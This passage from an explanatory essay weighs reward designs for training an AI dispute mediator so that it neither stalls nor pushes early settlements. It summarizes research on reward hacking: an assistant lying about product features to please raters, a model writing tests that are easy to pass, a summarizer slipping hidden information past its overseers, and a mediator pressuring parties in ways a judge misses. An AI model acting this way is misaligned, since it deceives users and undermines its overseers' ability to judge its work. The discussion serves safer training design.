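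This matters only if training counts the later cases, or if the company chooses between versions by their total number of settlements. The company could cancel the bonus for an agreement whenever the same dispute returns, much as Fin cancels its charge when a customer comes back to the same conversation.

### Waiting to see whether the agreement holds

In the refund case, a marketplace could check its own records after thirty days to see whether the buyer received the money and both reviews had changed. This would cost very little. But if two separated parents agree on who collects the children from school, someone has to ask them whether they are keeping to the agreement.

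The reward is also sparse, because a whole dispute produces a single yes or no. Suppose asking to see the original listing raises the chance of a durable settlement from 85% to 87%. A researcher would need about 4,700 disputes with the question and as many without it to detect the difference reliably. If only three in ten people answered the follow-up, each group would need about 16,000 disputes. By the time the answers arrived, the developer might have replaced the version of the mediator that handled those disputes.

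Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe the same problem for chatbots that give personal advice. Feedback on later outcomes is sparser and noisier, and training tends to optimize for plentiful signals such as engagement. They still argue for rewarding later outcomes, including reduced regret and lasting progress towards a person's goals. But a developer who starts by rewarding durable settlements might find training too slow, add a reward for replies to speed it up, and bring back the incentive to stall.

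The mediator could also learn to favour terms that are easy to keep. If the buyer and seller agree to leave everything as it is, neither can break the agreement. If sellers often fail to pay, they will pay small refunds more reliably than large ones, so training will favour the side more likely to break its promises. The developer must also decide what to do about people who never answer. Counting their silence as success would repeat the mistake of billing for customers who left in frustration.

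### Ratings given after the consequences

A simulation could provide the consequences much sooner. Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees the result before giving a score. The simulator may be wrong, but it doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the future sound better than it is.

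In the main experiment, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. Training the assistant on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered their actual benefit. One version claimed that two of the products had 8K resolution, while a version trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the two kinds of assistant. Participants asked about a required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it, after which all participants rated the service again. True utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

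| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only immediate ratings could not have told which was better. The differences are large, but the participants weren't spending their own money, and the study covered only ten scenarios with responses prepared in advance.

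The method should work better against premature settlement than against stalling. A buyer who has just accepted a deal might be pleased with it at first, then lower the rating after seeing that the seller's hostile review is still up. After a stalled mediation, the buyer might see that the refund arrived and be grateful, without realizing it could have come nine days earlier. To penalize stalling, the simulation would also have to show what would have happened if the mediator had proposed the trade at the fourth exchange.

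Keeping the simulator independent of the mediation would also be hard. A television's resolution doesn't change during a chat about it, so the simulator doesn't need the chat as input. But whether a seller keeps a promise may depend on how the mediator treated the seller, and a simulator without information about the mediation would miss this. If the simulator were given the transcript, the transcript could bias its predictions, and the mediator might learn to write transcripts that make agreements look durable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations.

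Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly to feedback based on outcomes, using loan applications as an example. A language model summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the decision. In one version, they scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. A mediator scored on simulated endings might similarly learn phrases that make simulated parties cooperate but have no effect on real ones.

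### Paying for progress

Rewarding progress gives the mediator feedback after every exchange without rewarding the exchange itself, provided the developer defines progress carefully. Suppose a program rates how close the buyer and seller are to agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating rises from 0.2 to 0.6, falls to 0.3 when the mediator reopens an issue, and then returns to 0.6. The table compares this detour with going straight from 0.2 to 0.6.

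| What the developer pays for | With the detour | Without the detour |
|---|---|---|
| The rating at each point | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gains only | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Changes in both directions | 0.4 | 0.4 |

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes rewarding the level of a measure from rewarding its improvement. Rewarding the level amounts to rewarding engagement, because every extra round at 0.6 earns another 0.6 points. If only gains are rewarded, a mediator earns more by reopening an issue and resolving it again than by resolving it once, the same flaw that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. If losses subtract as many points as gains add, the mediator earns nothing by reopening the issue.

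Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers the general case. Let Φ(s) be the measure of progress in situation s, and let the extra reward for moving from s to s′ be:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to any reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Klassen (2016) gives a short proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. With the extra reward, this return becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that situation, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

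For the result to hold when a dispute can end in different ways, the measure should drop to the same value, usually zero, whether the parties settle or walk out. In the example with the detour, the closing message would then lose 0.6 points. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to −0.2, the same as on the direct route. The mediator can't gain by making the parties look closer to agreement than they are, because it loses the inflated amount when the case closes.

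A developer might remove that deduction because it looks like a penalty for finishing. Removing it for settlements would in effect add a bonus for closing the case while the rating is high. The bonus might be useful, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the mediator could earn more reward by inflating the rating.

The theorem also means that progress rewards of this kind can't correct a bad base reward. In the settle-or-hold model with a 5-point bonus and a 5% drop-out rate, holding forever was worth 16.8 points and settling at once was worth 6. If the rating is 0.6, the extra reward lowers these values to 16.2 and 5.4, so holding is still better by 10.8 points.

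If the base reward is sound, progress rewards can help the mediator learn faster. Klassen describes an agent that must collect flags on a grid in a fixed order, with a progress measure based on how many it has collected. In the refund case, the program could count how many of the four issues the parties have settled, which would probably be harder to inflate than a judge's general impression. In ProMediAgent's training, nothing ensured that the judge's scores for gains and losses cancelled out.

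### Training that looks one step ahead

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on the boxes, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives the score without seeing the outcome. A message therefore gets no credit for rewards that arrive many rounds later.

Suppose a mediator earns 1 point per exchange and a 5-point bonus for resolving the dispute. At the fourth exchange, asking about the stitching earns 1 point and proposing the obvious trade earns 6. The sixteen exchanges that might follow the question no longer count, so the mediator has no reason to prefer asking. Expert approval can still reward useful questions. If nobody has seen the original listing, an expert might give 8 points for asking to see it and none for proposing terms. Asking would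 then earn 9 points and proposing would earn 6. If the expert gave only 4 points for asking, the mediator would do better to propose terms too soon, so the approval has to be worth more than the 5-point bonus.

This method fails with continuation labels because their reward arrives immediately. In the earlier example, the approval score for closing the case would have to exceed the score for asking a needless question by more than 0.88 points to offset the label's higher reward for the question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. Meta's developers used similar predictions about users only for selecting training examples, which limits the problem but doesn't correct the labels.

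The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task. A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

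In the box task, agents trained to look one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended. Their approval scores came from a policy that already behaved well, which a mediation company would rarely have. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the agents had to look further ahead to perform well, but over a range of look-ahead lengths they still solved the task without blocking the camera. The coding and loan tasks had only two steps each, so there is little evidence about long conversations.

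Experts would have to rate many messages or train a model to rate them. An AI judge would be cheaper, but the judges that Williams and colleagues used to filter training data let through harmful behaviour that looked innocent in individual messages. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that agents trained this way won't learn good strategies that their overseers fail to recognize. In January 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

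A company could undo the protection without changing the training horizon. If the people scoring messages knew which ones had kept past users talking, they might approve of those, and their scores would restore the long-term incentive. Releasing whichever version has the best retention could have a similar effect, since selection led even Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted agents to invest in the future.

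### Leaving some effects out of the reward

A company might want to keep a retention reward because it also reflects good service. A developer could then try to remove the part of the reward that comes from keeping disputes open. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method in which the developer marks part of the situation as *delicate*, meaning that a good reward for it is hard to write and manipulating it can easily cause harm. Training then counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part.

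In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the developer marks the person's position as delicate, training calculates the rewards as though the person were still on the path. Pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will still take the short way.

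For a mediator, the delicate part could be whether the dispute is still open. Suppose the mediator earns 1 point when a party writes again after a week. If 70% of parties with open disputes write again, and 10% of parties with settled disputes come back with a new one, keeping a dispute open earns 0.7 points on average and settling it earns 0.1. The developer could instead calculate both rewards as though the dispute had closed when an ordinary mediator would have closed it. Keeping it open would then earn at most 0.1, and less if the delay had annoyed the party. The mediator could still be rewarded for good service that brings people back with new disputes.

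The developer needs a simulator for this calculation, because no one can observe the same dispute both closed and left open at the same point. Experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps. The developer also has to choose an ordinary mediator for comparison, and choosing a slow one would make delay look normal.

The researchers tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, marking users' preferences as delicate. Preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted because users grew more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method removes an incentive but doesn't prevent side effects, so a mediator that asks too many questions out of habit would still prolong disputes.

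The choice of what to mark as delicate also matters. The researchers left users' loyalty unmarked because they thought a recommender may build loyalty through good service. But a mediator rewarded for retention might build it by making people feel unable to talk to each other without help. Marking the parties' anger as delicate, on the other hand, would leave the mediator with no incentive to calm them down.

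### Why human mediators avoid fees that depend on the result

Paying only for settlements would remove a human mediator's financial reason to stall, but the profession discourages such fees. Under the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator should not agree to a fee that depends on the result or size of the settlement, and may depart from this rule only for very strong reasons. The standards are still in use, and the Pennsylvania Bar Association adopted them in May 2025.

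The rule on fees is meant to protect the mediator's impartiality. A mediator who earns nothing without a settlement has a reason to press whichever party seems more likely to give in. A separate rule forbids mediators from undermining the parties' free choice for the sake of "higher settlement rates" or "increased fees". In Slaw's *Show Me the Money* (2024), Jerry Mings advises mediators to explain that their fees pay for the process, not for a settlement.

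*Contingency fees for mediators* cites a minority argument against the ban, by the law professor Scott Peppet, that a mediator can have an interest in the outcome and still be neutral. Guidelines from the Hawaii State Judiciary note that nearly every standard that has considered such fees prohibits them, but also include an option to allow them in special cases where both sides have competent advice. The argument for that option is that a ban prevents experienced parties from choosing an arrangement they want.

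These are professional judgements, not measurements of how mediators behave when paid by result. The concern still applies to an AI mediator trained on a resolution bonus. If more tired buyers sign when told that this is their last chance for a refund, training will make the mediator more likely to say so in every similar dispute. The buyer can ask a human mediator about fees, and the standards require a complete answer. A company could likewise tell the parties what it trained its mediator to maximize.

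### Scoring fairness and consent

A training reward doesn't have to depend on settlement alone. The *Model Standards* define a free choice as voluntary, uncoerced and informed, and list fairness, participation, mutual respect and timeliness as qualities mediators should promote. A grader could score each mediation on all of these, and the timeliness score would penalize stalling.

Adding the scores together can still reward pressure. Suppose pressure raises the chance of a signature from 60% to 90%, and the mediator earns 10 points for a signature and 2 for respecting the parties' free choice. Without pressure, it earns an average of 8 points. With pressure, it loses the 2 points but averages 9 from signatures, so pressure scores higher. If the developer instead gives the 10 points only when the agreement also passes the consent check, the mediator averages 6 points without pressure and none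 with it.

That assumes the judge always notices pressure. Pressure becomes the better policy once the judge misses it more than two-thirds of the time. The mediator would also have a reason to find forms of pressure that the judge doesn't notice. The *Model Standards* acknowledge that even a human mediator in the room can't guarantee that each party has chosen freely, and a judge that sees only the transcript has less evidence. Asking the parties privately whether they felt pressured would help, though some will blame the mediator for a deal they just dislike.

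For a marketplace, the most promising combination is a bonus for settlements that held, according to its own records, and a small penalty for each round. The mediator would get the bonus only if the mediation passed a consent check. The company would have to wait weeks for its training data and pay people to check a sample of the judge's decisions. Where nobody can verify the outcome cheaply, expert approval of individual messages may be a better use of the money.

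| Signal | Effect on stalling | Effect on premature settlement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per round | Reduces it if the charge exceeds the gain from delay | Increases it, and can encourage walk-outs | Simple arithmetic; a tiny charge failed in a grid task |
| Flat reward per case | Removes the incentive, but teaches nothing | None by itself | Simple arithmetic; indirect evidence from lawyers' fees |
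| Resolution bonus | Removes the incentive if there is no engagement reward | Increases it | One mediator trained on a related reward, with simulated parties |
| Bonus for durable settlement | Removes the incentive to continue past the useful rounds, given a small charge or discounting | Reduces it | Worked example only |
| Ratings after the consequences | Uncertain unless raters see what a quicker mediator would have achieved | Probably reduces it | Good for shopping advice, none for disputes |
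| Progress, counting gains and losses | Leaves the best policy unchanged | Leaves the best policy unchanged | Mathematical proof |
| Short horizon with expert approval | Blocks credit from later rounds, but not continuation labels | Depends on the experts' scores | Small experiments, none with mediators |
| Leaving out chosen effects | Weakens the incentive if the simulator is accurate | Little direct effect | Simulations in which harmful drift slowed but continued |
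| Fairness and consent check | Small, unless it also scores timeliness | Reduces it if the judge can detect pressure | Worked example and professional judgement |
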